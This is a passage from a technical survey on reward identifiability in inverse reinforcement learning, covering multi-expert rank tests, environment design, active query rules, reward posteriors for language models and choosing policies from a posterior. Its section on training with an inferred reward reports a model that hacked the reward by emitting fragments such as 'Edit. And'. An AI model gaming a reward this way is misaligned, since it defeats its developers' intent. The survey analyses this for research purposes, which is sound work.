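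The observer must also know the discount factors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) tests the case where they are unknown. In a toy environment with two experts, every pair of discount factors on a fine grid was compatible with some reward, and about 40% of these rewards generalised badly to new tasks. But in the main experiments, only the true discount factors were compatible with a reward.

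### A rank test for several experts

Cao and colleagues' condition is awkward to check as stated. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn it into a calculation. For each action a, they write the block

[I − γ₁T₁ₐ, I − γ₂T₂ₐ]

where T₁ₐ and T₂ₐ are the transition matrices for that action in the two environments, and they stack the blocks for all actions. The result has 2|S| columns. Each linear dependency among the columns corresponds to a shaping term that the environments share, and the constant always supplies one. The reward is therefore recoverable up to a constant if and only if the matrix has rank 2|S| − 1. For three experts, a larger matrix of the same kind must have rank 3|S| − 1.

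The rank was 35, as required, in all 100 randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 states. On a grid of 100 cells, reducing how often a move went astray from 40% to 20% was enough, as was changing only the discount factor.

If the observer has only estimates of the transition probabilities, small errors can make a deficient matrix look adequate. Rolland and colleagues give a safety margin based on the second-smallest singular value, which measures how close the matrix is to having one more dependency. With four actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and an error of at most 0.01 in each transition matrix, that singular value must exceed about 0.025.

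Some ambiguity remains however many experts are observed. Suppose the state includes the weather z, which nobody can influence, and the reward includes a bonus u(z) that depends only on the weather. For each environment, let w(z) be the expected discounted total of present and future bonuses. Then w(z) − γE[w(z′)] = u(z), so the bonus is a shaping term in every environment, even if the weather evolves differently in each. Rolland and colleagues use a similar argument to prove that a reward is never identifiable up to a constant when part of the state evolves independently of everything else.

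Failure to identify the reward may not matter for predicting behaviour in a new environment. If observing a third expert there would rule out none of the rewards that fit the first two experts, all those rewards lead to the same optimal policy there. Rolland and colleagues express this as another rank condition and show that it is necessary and sufficient. They tested it on a grid of 400 states where a random wind pushes the agent. Data from four experts facing different winds did not identify the reward, but the reward fitted to those data gave the optimal policy under a new wind distribution, and adding more experts did not improve the result.

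Rolland and colleagues also used an economic model of a firm that chooses how much to invest while its productivity varies randomly. The model has 400 states, so a single expert leaves 400 unidentified directions. Two experts facing productivity shocks of different sizes gave a matrix of rank 552 with 800 columns, which leaves 248 unidentified directions. The data still transferred to an environment with shocks 15 times larger than the larger of the two. When the reward was restricted to a weighted sum of output, existing capital and new investment, the two experts determined all three weights exactly. This also fixed the reward's additive constant, because no combination of these features is constant.

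### Environments that the observer chooses

Behaviour in some environments rules out more reward functions than behaviour in others. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two grids with the same reward features but different layouts. Every reward that fits the behaviour in the first grid also fits the behaviour in the second, but some that fit the second do not fit the first, because the second grid's paths allow fewer comparisons between features. An observer who can build or select environments should therefore be able to learn the reward faster.

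In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) study the extreme case, in which the observer may set any transition probabilities. They propose a two-stage scheme and assume that the expert is exactly optimal, that its reward depends only on the state, and that the observer sees the expert's whole policy.

1. Pair up the states, and let the expert choose in each pair between remaining where it is and moving to the other state. Its choices eliminate half the candidates for the best state in one experiment. Repeating this finds the best state, and a similar search finds the worst.
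2. Make the best and worst states inescapable. In every other state, offer a choice between staying forever and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. Adjust α separately for each state by binary search until the expert is nearly indifferent.

If the expert is indifferent at α = 0.3, the state's reward lies 70% of the way from the worst state's reward to the best state's. Since each experiment tests all states at once, the number of experiments grows only with log(d/ε) for d states and an error of ε. For 100 states and an error of 0.01, about 21 experiments are enough, seven for each search.

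Even this scheme cannot determine the reward's scale or an added constant. Amin and Singh regard both as a choice of units, so they set the lowest reward to 0 and the highest to 1. The scheme also cannot rule out a reward that is the same everywhere, which fits any behaviour.

Real observers have a more limited choice of environments. For a fixed list, Amin and Singh propose a greedy rule that picks the environment whose least informative outcome would still remove the largest volume of compatible rewards. They prove that this rule performs nearly as well as the best possible strategy if it is allowed more experiments by a logarithmic factor. Volume alone can be misleading because a set of rewards can have little volume and still be very long in one direction, but Amin and Singh also measured the largest error in any state's reward.

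The test used 10 × 10 mazes in which the observer could place walls. One cell had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had 0. The best method restricted to one maze had an error above 5. After 25 mazes, the error was 0.27 with the greedy rule and 0.97 with the better of two random strategies. The greedy rule had reached an error of 0.97 after 16 mazes.

*Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2022) applies the same idea to a Boltzmann expert and a full posterior. For each candidate environment, the method finds the policy with the smallest expected loss under the current posterior, where loss is how much less return the policy earns than one planned with knowledge of the reward. The expert then demonstrates in the environment where this minimum expected loss is largest. In one maze with three goals, the expert always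 walked to the nearest, so more demonstrations in that maze would never have revealed the other two. Demonstrations in three mazes chosen by the method revealed all three goals and most of the dangerous cells.

If the expected loss reaches zero in every available environment, the posterior's average reward gives an optimal policy in all of them. The posterior may still be wide, because the rule is designed to ignore uncertainty that does not affect decisions in those environments. The guarantee therefore does not cover other environments.

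### Assumptions that add knowledge

Assumptions can replace some of this extra data, but they may make an answer unique without making it correct. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes two normalisations that resolve the shaping ambiguity, one from econometrics and one from machine learning. Setting a reference action's payoff to zero, a normalisation of this kind, adds information if the payoff really is zero, as when a firm closes. Otherwise, it selects one member of the set of equivalent reward functions, and the table above shows how much predictions for a new discount factor can depend on that choice.

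The assumption that rewards depend only on the state is more open to challenge, because data can contradict it. In 2018 Justin Fu and colleagues gave a condition under which this assumption identifies the reward up to a constant. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them, and the condition requires chains of these links to connect all the states. In the two-state example, state 1 can lead to itself or to state 2, so the two are linked. Cao and colleagues show that the condition is necessary and sufficient when actions have deterministic outcomes. When outcomes are random, the condition can hold without the reward being identified. For example, if there is only one action and it can lead to any state, all states are linked, but the expert never makes a choice that could reveal the reward. The condition is sufficient if each state also has as many independent actions as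 it has possible next states.

Rolland and colleagues point out that an observer can identify a state-only reward from one expert under the same condition on the environment as an unrestricted reward from two experts with different discount factors. Assuming that the reward depends only on the state can therefore replace a second expert. An observer who can find a second expert should prefer that expert's data, which can also show whether the assumption was true.

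*Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim et al., 2021) studies how identifiability depends on the environment. According to Cao and colleagues, the paper assumes a task of fixed length and a reward that can depend on the action but does not change over time. The approaching deadline then serves the same purpose as a second environment. In the two-state example, suppose the expert makes two decisions, with λ = 1 and no reward after the second.

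- With one decision left, the odds of staying show how the rewards of the two actions differ within each state.
- With two left, the odds in state 1 also depend on 0.9 times the difference between the values of ending up in state 1 and in state 2. The observer already knows the other part of these odds, so subtraction gives the difference in value.

This difference links the rewards in the two states, so all four rewards are determined up to a constant. Cao and colleagues extend the result to random transitions and a known final reward. The expert must be able to reach every state at a common time, and its possible action sequences must divide its time among the states in sufficiently varied ways. The result fails if the environment moves in a fixed cycle, such as day and night. Like the state-only assumption, the assumption that the reward stays constant over time can turn out not to fit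 the observed policy.

### Priors that only choose

If the reward may change at every step, even a task of fixed length leaves the reward with one free number per state and time step. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, try two ways of choosing among the rewards that fit. The first is to find the reward that changes least often. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step, extending each period for as long as a single reward can explain the policy, and they prove that this minimises the number of changes. The second is to find rewards that combine a small number of unknown features. They arrange the rewards for all time steps in a matrix and minimise the sum of its singular values, a standard substitute for rank that is easier to optimise.

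These preferences always produce an answer, which a strict assumption may not. If an expert's reward changed at every step, the first method would still return a reward that explains the policy perfectly with as few changes as possible, and the observer could not detect the mistake from the fit. The preference for few changes is informative only if the observer has independent reasons to think that such experts seldom change what they want. The second method does not determine the features uniquely, because mixing the recovered features and adjusting their weights gives the same rewards. Shehab and colleagues aligned their features with the true ones before comparing results, which a user could not do without knowing the true features.

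Their first experiment also separates the ambiguity that would remain even with unlimited data from the uncertainty caused by limited data. The expert acted for 50 steps on a 5 × 5 grid, and its reward changed five times. Given the exact policy, the algorithm could use the preference for few changes to choose among rewards, and it found all five changes. When it had to estimate the policy from trajectories, it needed eight million to find all five, and it found an average of 3.5 with one million and 1.1 with 200,000. With less data, the algorithm has to tolerate larger errors in the estimated policy, so a single reward can explain a longer period.

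The second method did well when the environment changed. Shehab and colleagues inferred the reward in an open grid, then planned with it in one grid with barriers and another with cells that were hard to leave. They measured how well the resulting policies predicted an expert who planned with the true reward. The inferred reward closed 94% of the gap between reusing the old policy and planning with the true reward in the first grid, and 73% in the second. In the grid with barriers, two rival methods did worse than the old policy. The true reward combined two features, so the preference was correct here.

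### Choosing where the expert starts

An observer who cannot alter the environment may still be able to choose where each demonstration begins. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* scores each possible start state s₀ by the information that a demonstration τ from there should provide about the reward:

E[log p(τ|r,s₀) − log p(τ|s₀,D)]

The first term measures how predictable the demonstration would be if the observer knew the reward r, and the second measures how predictable it is given what the observer currently knows. The score, called Reward-EIG (EIG stands for expected information gain), is high where plausible rewards imply confident but conflicting predictions.

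With fixed dynamics, these queries can reduce uncertainty from limited data faster than random demonstrations. They can also provide information about rewards in states the expert would not otherwise reach. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour describe this ambiguity for a fixed starting distribution. The queries cannot reduce the ambiguity from potential-based shaping, because such shaping leaves the expert's action probabilities unchanged from any starting state.

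Reward-EIG at least does not favor queries for the sake of learning shaping terms, since a demonstration provides information about them only through the prior. A rule that always queried the state with the widest reward posterior might query the same state forever.

Earlier rules have similar faults. One method from 2023 selects start states from which the expert's actions are hard to predict. In a grid with a jail that nobody can leave, all actions in the jail are equally good, so the expert chooses at random and the method selects the jail every time. It learned nothing useful, while Reward-EIG led to an optimal policy within ten queries in all 16 runs.

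Manuel Lopes and colleagues introduced active IRL in 2009. Their method queries the state where the expert's action probabilities are most uncertain. Suppose a state has two actions, one with reward 1 and the other equally likely to have reward 5 or 7, and β = 2. The expert then takes the better action either 99.97% or 99.9994% of the time. The method gives this state a score of one bit of uncertainty, even though the best action is already obvious and thousands of observations might not distinguish the two cases. It would therefore query this state before a state that scores 0.86 bits and whose best action is unknown.

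Other rules aim to find a good policy rather than the reward. In 2018, Daniel Brown, Yuchen Cui and Scott Niekum proposed ActiveVaR, which picks the start state with the greatest risk of regret, measured as a high percentile of regret under the posterior. Regret is the return that the current policy loses compared with an optimal one. But the loss may come from a decision much later in the trajectory, where a query would be more useful.

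PAC-EIG, the other new rule in the 2025 study, selects queries for the information they give about whether the current policy's choice in each state is right, nearly right or wrong. The goal is a probably approximately correct (PAC) policy, meaning one whose regret is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The queries provably reach this goal eventually. As long as no policy meets the standard, some state has at least a δ/|S| chance of a serious mistake, and observing the expert there provides a minimum amount of information on average. This can't continue indefinitely because the total uncertainty is finite.

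This was the first such guarantee for active IRL with an imperfect expert, but the bound is very loose. For 100 states, four actions, γ = 0.9, β = 4 and ε = δ = 0.1, it is about 1.5 trillion queries. In experiments on 10 × 10 grids with β = 4, a version of PAC-EIG that gives more weight to frequently visited states met the standard within 50 queries. The probability in the guarantee is a posterior probability, so it is only as reliable as the prior and the expert model.

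On those grids, which had only two possible start states in ordinary use, Reward-EIG and ActiveVaR learned similar amounts about the reward, but both left more regret than the weighted rule, which ignored irrelevant parts of the grid. On 8 × 8 grids where every cell was a possible start, the rules aimed at the reward and at regret performed similarly, and ActiveVaR roughly matched them. A policy can meet the PAC standard even when the posterior remains as wide as before along shaping directions.

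These rules need a posterior that responds to new data. Bajgar and colleagues (2026) used Reward-EIG with three inference methods on random grids, requesting up to 30 five-step demonstrations. Their Q-based variational method nearly matched the sampler ValueWalk, while AVRIL did much worse and stopped improving after ten queries. They conclude that AVRIL's uncertainty did not update enough to guide useful queries. This fits the earlier calculation, in which AVRIL's variance depended on a tuning parameter and not on the number of demonstrations.

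They also tested the Q-based method in Lunar Lander, a game with continuous states. The program began with one expert trajectory. For each query, it chose a starting state from 100 candidates and received a ten-step demonstration. Over ten runs, both Reward-EIG and ActiveVaR did substantially better than random choice. The candidates came from states the expert had already visited, so these queries mainly reduced sampling uncertainty. Choosing well only required ranking the candidates sensibly, which the method could do even if all its posteriors were too wide or too narrow by the same factor.

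## Reward posteriors for language models

When the expert is a language model, an observer can treat each prompt as a state and each whole completion as an action. Nothing follows the completion, so the observer has no later rewards to discount and no planning to do. The reward is a weighted sum w·φ(o) of the numbers φ(o) that a fixed neural network computes from the completion o. Each likelihood evaluation therefore takes very little compute. But w usually contains thousands of weights, and the data may leave many combinations of them undetermined.

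### From two models to a likelihood

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a language model to earn a high reward, with a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with, the baseline. The best policy under this penalty is

π_E(o|p) = π_B(o|p) exp(βR(p,o)) / Z(p)

where p is the prompt, π_B is the baseline, 1/β is the weight of the penalty, and Z(p) makes the probabilities sum to one. This is the maximum-entropy expert again, except that it values closeness to the baseline instead of randomness.

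Computing Z(p) means summing over every possible completion. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ completions of 20 tokens. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, avoid the sum by comparing the two models. Take one completion from each, shuffle them, and call them a and b. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a came from the expert is

π_E(a)π_B(b) / (π_E(a)π_B(b) + π_B(a)π_E(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R(a) − R(b))))

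because Z and the baseline probabilities cancel. This is the same logistic formula that Bayesian REX uses for preferences between trajectories. Beigi and colleagues usually compare one expert completion with four from the baseline, which gives a similar formula with five terms in the denominator.

Suppose the baseline writes a toxic completion 25% of the time and the expert 2% of the time, and the reward depends only on toxicity. The baseline's completion is the only toxic one in 24.5% of pairs, and the expert's is the only toxic one in 1.5%. The ratio is 16.3, so with β = 1 the reward for a non-toxic completion is ln 16.3 ≈ 2.8 higher than for a toxic one. In the other 74% of pairs, the two completions have equal rewards. Choosing the completion with the higher true reward, and guessing at random when they tie, would therefore identify the expert's completion only 61.5% of the time.

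### What the pairs leave undetermined

Adding a constant c(p) to the reward of every completion of a prompt p leaves the differences R(a) − R(b) unchanged, so the preference probabilities stay the same. This is the simplest form of potential shaping, because without a next state the shaping term v(s) − γE[v(s′)] is just v(s). Beigi and colleagues prove that these constants are all that remains undetermined if the reward can be any function and the pairs are unlimited. Two rewards that give the same probabilities also give the same log-odds, and therefore the same differences between completions of each prompt. Their proof sets β to 1. If β is unknown, the scale of the reward is also undetermined.

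With reward weights and a finite number of pairs, much more can remain open. Let Δφ_i be the features of the expert's completion minus those of the baseline's in pair i. The likelihood is

p(D|w) = Π_i 1 / (1 + exp(−βw·Δφ_i))

If a weight direction u satisfies u·Δφ_i = 0 for every pair i, adding u to the weights leaves the likelihood unchanged. With 2,048 features, a thousand pairs leave at least 1,048 independent directions of this kind. New pairs can rule out some of them, but not those along which two completions of the same prompt never differ. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, likewise says that pairwise human preferences can identify only directions that affect reward differences. *ResponseRank* (2025) adds that comparisons are meaningful only between items or features that are connected by similar training comparisons.

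For example, let the three features be toxicity, length and grammatical errors, and suppose that Δφ = (−1, −2, 0) in every pair. The expert's text is always less toxic and shorter than the other model's, and has the same number of grammatical errors. Weights of (−1, 0, 0), which penalise only toxicity, fit exactly as well as (0, −0.5, 0), which penalise only length. Given many pairs with a reward difference of 1, and the same Gaussian prior on each weight, the posterior mean is (−0.2, −0.4, 0). These weights penalise length more than toxicity and ignore grammar, so a model trained on this reward could score highly by writing short, ungrammatical fragments.

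Beigi and colleagues tested how well their method recovers known rewards. They trained language models on five existing reward models, then fitted a separate network to the resulting completions. The network's scores agreed with the known reward on 84–88% of preference judgements. GPT-4 preferred a new model trained on the recovered reward to the original expert in 46–49% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no overall preference. The rank correlation with the true reward rose from 0.79 with 5,000 pairs to 0.89 with 50,000 and stayed there with 100,000. If that correlation compares completions of different prompts, the undetermined constants may partly explain why it stopped rising. The method returns a single reward, so it gives no measure of uncertainty.

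### The Alignment Auditor

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, used the pairwise likelihood to compute a posterior. They trained six small language models with proximal policy optimisation (PPO) to avoid toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. The baselines wrote toxic continuations for 12–26% of a set of high-risk prompts, and most of the trained experts did so for 2% or less. The observer saw pairs of completions of about 20 tokens, one from a baseline and one from its trained expert. As features, the researchers used standardised averages of a language model's internal states. They gave the feature weights independent zero-mean Gaussian priors and approximated the posterior with a mean-field Gaussian.

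For Llama-3.2-1B, the inferred reward favoured the expert's completion in about 75% of pairs, which may be close to the best possible, as the toxicity example suggests. When texts were scored one at a time, a random harmless text scored higher than a random toxic one 83% of the time, and 92% of the time with the larger Llama-3.1-8B. The pairs alone could not guarantee this, because they do not determine how completions of different prompts compare. The assumption that one set of weights applies to every completion makes them comparable, and the result is evidence that this assumption works here.

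The calibration figures are harder to interpret, because the accuracy and Brier score that Bou and colleagues report cannot come from the same probabilities on the same pairs. The Brier score is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities. Whenever the reward is higher for the wrong completion, the right one has a probability below 50%, so the squared error is at least 0.25. With 24.8% of pairs wrong, the Brier score must be at least 0.062, but the reported value is 0.053. One possible explanation is Platt scaling, which recalibrates the probabilities by fitting a new logistic curve to the reward scores. If every pair lists the expert completion first, that curve can raise all the probabilities simply because the first completion is always the right one.

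### One round or five

Bou and colleagues divided the pairs into five equal rounds and used the posterior from each round as the prior for the next. They measured contraction by the log-determinant of the covariance matrix, which for a mean-field Gaussian is the sum of the logarithms of the variances. The log-determinant was −196 with one round and −897 with five. They conclude that sequential updates "effectively eliminate non-identifiability in the reward space". Pairwise accuracy was 0.7597 with one round and 0.7524 with five.

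Exact Bayesian updating gives the same posterior however the observer divides the data, because it multiplies the prior by the same likelihoods in one step or in five. The comparison between single-round and five-round inference therefore depends on whether the single round used all the pairs or only a fifth of them. The paper supports both readings. Its discussion of reward hacking treats single-round inference as the first of the five rounds, but it also reports that accuracy increased across the rounds. If the single round were the first, accuracy would have fallen from 0.7597 to 0.7524, unless the two figures came from separate runs.

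If the single round used all the pairs, both fits had the same evidence, and the difference of 701 came from how the fits were computed. Each round had 3,000 optimisation steps, so the sequential fit had 15,000 in total.

If the single round used a fifth of the pairs, the sequential fit may have contracted more because it had five times as much data. The size of the difference is consistent with this. If the prior variance is 1 and the data inform 2,048 weights equally, a log-determinant of −196 means that one round raised each weight's precision from 1 to 1.10. Five such rounds would raise it to 1.50 and give a log-determinant of −833, not far from the reported −897. If so, the extra contraction is real, but one fit to all the pairs would also have produced it.

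### Why the log-determinant had to fall

Once the optimiser has converged, the mean-field variance of weight j is

v_j = 1 / (1/σ₀² + β² Σ_i p_i(1 − p_i)Δφ_ij²)

where σ₀² is the prior variance, Δφ_ij is the difference in feature j, and p_i(1 − p_i) is averaged over the fitted Gaussian, with p_i the predicted probability for pair i. No term in the sum is negative. In a sequential fit, each round adds its own terms to the precision left by the last, so the log-determinant falls in every round whether or not the pairs constrain any new direction. Bou and colleagues suggest that an expanding posterior would reveal conflicting evidence, but under this formula only imperfect optimisation could make it expand.

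The posterior would also contract if the labels were meaningless. If a coin toss decided which completion counted as the expert's, most predictions would stay near 50%, where p(1 − p) is 0.25, compared with about 0.05 for a prediction of 95%. Random labels could therefore shrink the posterior faster than real ones. Refitting with shuffled labels would be an easy control.

Mean-field variances also shrink along directions that the data leave free, as in the earlier example with two weights. With 2,048 weights, the resulting error in the log-determinant can be very large. Suppose the prior variance is 1 and each mean-field variance is 0.645, so the mean-field log-determinant is −897. If the features vary independently across pairs, the exact log-determinant is also −897. If every pair differs along the same direction, to which all the features contribute equally, the exact value is −7, because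 the data identify that direction and leave the other 2,047 unconstrained. The reported figure is compatible with both cases.

Models of different sizes are also hard to compare because the log-determinant is a sum over weights, and a larger model has more of them. *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025) lists the width of the internal states as 2,048 for Llama-3.2-1B and 4,096 for Llama-3.1-8B. The table below gives the results per weight if the features keep that full width. The last column is the geometric mean of the variances.

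| Task and model | Rounds | Log-determinant | Per weight | Typical variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, 1B | 1 | −196 | −0.10 | 0.91 |
| Toxicity, 1B | 5 | −897 | −0.44 | 0.65 |
| Toxicity, 8B | 5 | −1,285 | −0.31 | 0.73 |
| Helpfulness, 1B | not stated | −778 | −0.38 | 0.68 |
| Helpfulness, 8B | not stated | −1,184 | −0.29 | 0.75 |

Bou and colleagues take the lower totals for the 8B model as a sign that its reward is more identifiable. Per weight, however, the 8B model has the higher value on both tasks, whatever prior variance the two models share. The mean-field variances are not enough to determine which model's reward is more identifiable. The 8B model's better separation of toxic from harmless text is more informative.

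A direct test would be to compute the eigenvalues of the matrix β² Σ_i p_i(1 − p_i)Δφ_iΔφ_iᵀ from the same pairs. The pairs barely constrain the reward in directions with eigenvalues near zero. The matrix has only 2,048 rows for the smaller model, so an ordinary computer can do this quickly.

### Uncertainty as a warning

The posterior also gives a variance for each completion's reward, which Bou and colleagues used to look for unfamiliar text. They inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts and tried to detect the affected completions. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a random affected completion gets a higher score than a random unaffected one, so guessing gives 0.5. Reward variance had an AUC of about 0.86 to 0.88, compared with about 0.63 to 0.71 for the posterior mean reward and between 0.55 and 0.58 for the toxicity classifier's own output.

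Reward variance is clearly useful for detection in this test, but its usefulness may depend little on the inferred reward. Under a mean-field Gaussian, the variance is Σ_j v_jφ_j². If the v_j are similar, this is roughly proportional to the squared distance between a text's features and the average text's. A prior with equal variances for all weights gives exactly such a distance before the observer has seen any pairs. Bou and colleagues found a correlation of 0.989 between reward variance and distance from the training data, as expected from this formula. Running the same detection test with the prior variance would show how much the demonstrations contribute.

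### Training a model on the inferred reward

The best evidence for the Alignment Auditor comes from training a model on its reward. Bou and colleagues used PPO to train the baseline on the posterior mean from each round. With the mean from round 1, training was unstable and the model hacked the reward, avoiding toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". With the means from rounds 2 to 5, it wrote fluent text on the right topic, and toxicity fell about as far as under the true reward. The toxicity curves average five runs.

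PPO is a much harder test of the reward model than accuracy on pairs because it searches for completions with high rewards, including kinds that neither model wrote in the demonstrations, exposing errors that ordinary pairs do not. The round-1 failure resembles the example in which the posterior mean rewarded brevity and ignored grammar. Later pairs evidently corrected something important, even though the reported accuracies for one and five rounds differ by less than a percentage point.

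The test supports the posterior mean but does not assess the posterior's width. PPO used only the mean, so a posterior ten times wider with the same mean would have produced the same model. The test also does not show that updating in rounds helped, because the improvement could have come from having more pairs or more optimisation steps. Training on the mean from one long fit to all the pairs would separate these explanations.

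### Rewards for individual tokens

An observer can also treat every token as an action and the text so far as the state. *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment*, by Cai, Yuan and colleagues, does this with a version of AVRIL, the variational method that learns only one estimate of the Q-values. Their network outputs a Q-value for each possible next token, along with a mean and standard deviation for the reward at each step. For preference data, the training objective raises the probability of the chosen text and lowers that of the rejected text. A further term pushes the chosen text's final reward above the rejected text's.

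Cai and colleagues compared the method with ordinary pairwise reward models on three preference datasets, using two small networks. In all six cases, the method ranked the chosen text higher more often than the pairwise model did, by between 0.25 and 7.3 percentage points. A version given only the chosen texts also did well and was the most accurate in two cases. The effect on language models trained with these rewards was smaller. On the helpfulness data, 97% of comparisons with a model trained on the ordinary pairwise reward were ties.

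The predicted choice of token depends only on differences between Q-values, so shaping is still possible, with one free number for each partial text. This is true even though the method is presented as modelling the true reward of each text instead of only differences between texts. Without discounting, the shaping terms cancel over a whole completion and leave only a constant for the prompt. Treating the completion as one action therefore avoids the ambiguity about how the reward is divided among tokens. In the token-by-token model, the prior and training objective have to resolve that ambiguity.

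The standard deviations are also doubtful as measures of uncertainty. The objective has the same soft Bellman constraint as AVRIL, where the variance depended on the constraint's weight λ and not on the number of demonstrations. Cai and colleagues evaluated accuracy and win rates, which do not test the spread.

### Ratings against a fixed standard

Another kind of data can determine the constant for each prompt, though more pairs cannot. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) studies a model in which each response has a Gaussian reward with its own mean r and standard deviation s. The reward itself varies, for instance because people disagree about the response, so this spread would remain even if the observer knew r and s exactly. Preferences alone do not uniquely determine either function, because adding a constant to every mean, or multiplying all the means and standard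 deviations by the same positive number, leaves the preferences unchanged.

The paper proves that two anchors, fixed levels τ₁ and τ₂ against which people judge each response, remove both ambiguities. Suppose 84% of judgements put a response above "acceptable", which the observer sets at 0, and 50% put it above "good", set at 1. A Gaussian variable is above its mean 50% of the time and above the point one standard deviation below its mean about 84% of the time, so the mean r is 1 and the standard deviation s is 1. Since people rate every response against the same two levels, the observer can also compare responses to different prompts. The numbers assigned to the anchors still determine the units, and the results depend on the assumption that "acceptable" and "good" mean the same thing for every prompt.

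## Choosing a reward or a policy from a posterior

Training a language model on the posterior mean reward reduces a distribution over rewards to a single policy. Alternatives include training on the most probable reward or choosing a policy that performs tolerably under all the rewards. The spread of the posterior matters for this choice only if plausible rewards favour different policies and choosing the wrong policy noticeably lowers the return.

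### The posterior-mean theorem

Suppose the user wants the policy with the highest return on average over the posterior. Ramachandran and Amir proved that the optimal policy for the posterior mean reward is the answer. For a fixed policy π, the return from state s is a weighted sum of rewards, V^π(s,R) = m(s,π)·R, where m(s,π) lists the expected discounted number of visits to each state. These visits depend on the policy and the transition probabilities but not on the reward, so averaging over the posterior gives

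E[V^π(s,R)] = m(s,π)·E[R] = V^π(s,E[R])

The right-hand side is the return under a single reward, the posterior mean. A standard planner can therefore find the best policy, and that policy is best from every starting state. It also has the smallest expected shortfall from V*(s,R), the best return achievable if R were known, because V*(s,R) doesn't depend on the chosen policy.

Ramachandran and Amir state the result for every norm of the vector of shortfalls, but their argument works state by state and supports it only for the sum. The result fails for the maximum norm in an example with two starting states and two equally probable rewards. In the first state, action A has a shortfall of 0 under one reward and 10 under the other, and in the second state these shortfalls are reversed. Action B always has a shortfall of 5.1. A third action has no shortfall where A's is 10, but a shortfall of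 20 where A's is 0. Action A is optimal for the mean reward in both states, with an average shortfall of 5. But choosing A in both states makes the larger of the two shortfalls 10 under either reward, while choosing B in both would keep it at 5.1.

The proof assumes that the transition probabilities are the same under every reward in the posterior, but they can differ from those of the environment where the expert acted. Lazzati and Metelli prove the same result for new dynamics, a new discount factor and a limit on the policy's expected cost. The theorem also assumes that the user is risk-neutral, so a gain of 10 under one reward makes up for a loss of 10 under an equally probable one. Finally, it assumes that the agent will learn nothing more about the reward while it acts.

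### The most probable reward

Choi and Kim argue in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the posterior mean averages over many rewards that don't fit the expert's behaviour, so planning with it can produce behaviour unlike the expert's. They recommend using the maximum a posteriori (MAP) reward, the most probable one, instead.

Their example is a chain of five states with two actions. The first action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the second returns to the leftmost state. The expert always chooses the first. The true rewards are 0.1 at the left end, 1 at the right end and 0 in between, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The observer knows the three middle rewards and infers the other two, which lie between 0 and 1. If a blocked move leaves the agent where it is, the expert's choice at the left end is optimal only when the reward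 there is below about 26% of the reward at the right end. The posterior mean fell outside this region, so a planner that used it would stay at the left end. The optimal policy under the MAP reward matched the expert's.

The priors in this example favour the MAP reward. Choi and Kim use normal distributions centred on the true values, 0.1 and 1, and describe the prior mean as equal to the true reward. Cutting the distributions off at 0 and 1 moves their means to 0.47 and 0.54 but leaves their peaks at the true values. The MAP reward also gave the right policy under a uniform prior, because the expert's actions are most probable when the left end is worth 0 and the right end 1.

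If the observer assumes an exactly optimal expert, the posterior mean reward always makes the expert's policy optimal, because an average of feasible rewards is itself feasible. A Boltzmann observer allows for mistakes, and after a short record it still gives some probability to rewards under which the expert's choice was a mistake. The mean reward can then favor a different choice, which has the higher expected return under the observer's posterior. If the expert kept making the same choice, a mistake would become less and less probable, and the conflict would disappear.

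The mean and the MAP reward therefore minimise different losses. Suppose that with probability 60% turning left gives a reward of 1 and turning right gives 0, and that with probability 40% left gives 0 and right gives 5. Under the MAP reward, the best choice is left, which is the better turn 60% of the time. Under the mean reward, it is right, which has an expected return of 2 compared with 0.6 for left. The mean suits a user who cares about the size of mistakes, while the MAP reward is suitable if only their frequency matters. The example also shows why rewards need comparable units. If the 5 came from an arbitrary choice of scale, as it can when the rationality coefficient is unknown, the decision to turn right is arbitrary too.

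When the weights are continuous, the MAP reward can also sit at a peak that holds very little probability, and it can change if the observer expresses the same posterior over Q-values instead of rewards. Ramachandran and Amir add that the MAP reward is less representative than the mean when the posterior has several peaks.

Choi and Kim also compared the two on gridworlds of up to 1,024 cells, using sampled posterior means. With the true Gaussian prior, the MAP policy lost less return in all four settings where the sampler produced a result, for example 0.45 against 0.54. The MAP weights were also slightly closer to the true weights. This is suspicious because an exact posterior mean has the lowest expected squared error when the prior and expert model are right. The sampler may not have converged, the simulated expert may not have matched the assumed one, or the difference may be due to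 chance. With a uniform prior, the mean weights were closer to the truth in all four settings, but the MAP policy still lost less return in three of them. These results are some evidence that MAP works well in practice, but they do little to show that it is better than the exact mean.

### Averaging over the worst rewards

A user may want to guard against rewards that are improbable but would make a policy disastrous. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) contrasts a self-driving car that meets an unfamiliar object on the road with a vacuuming robot that meets an unfamiliar floor pattern. The car should treat the object as a hazard, while the robot can carry on with little risk.

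They measure risk by conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst share q of the posterior. Suppose ten rewards are equally probable. A shortcut returns 10 under nine of them and −60 under the tenth, and a detour returns 2 under all ten. The shortcut has the higher mean, 3 compared with 2, but its CVaR is −60 for the worst tenth and (−60 + 10)/2 = −25 for the worst fifth. The simpler value-at-risk is only the return at the edge of the worst share. For the worst fifth it is 10, which does not reflect the possible return of −60.

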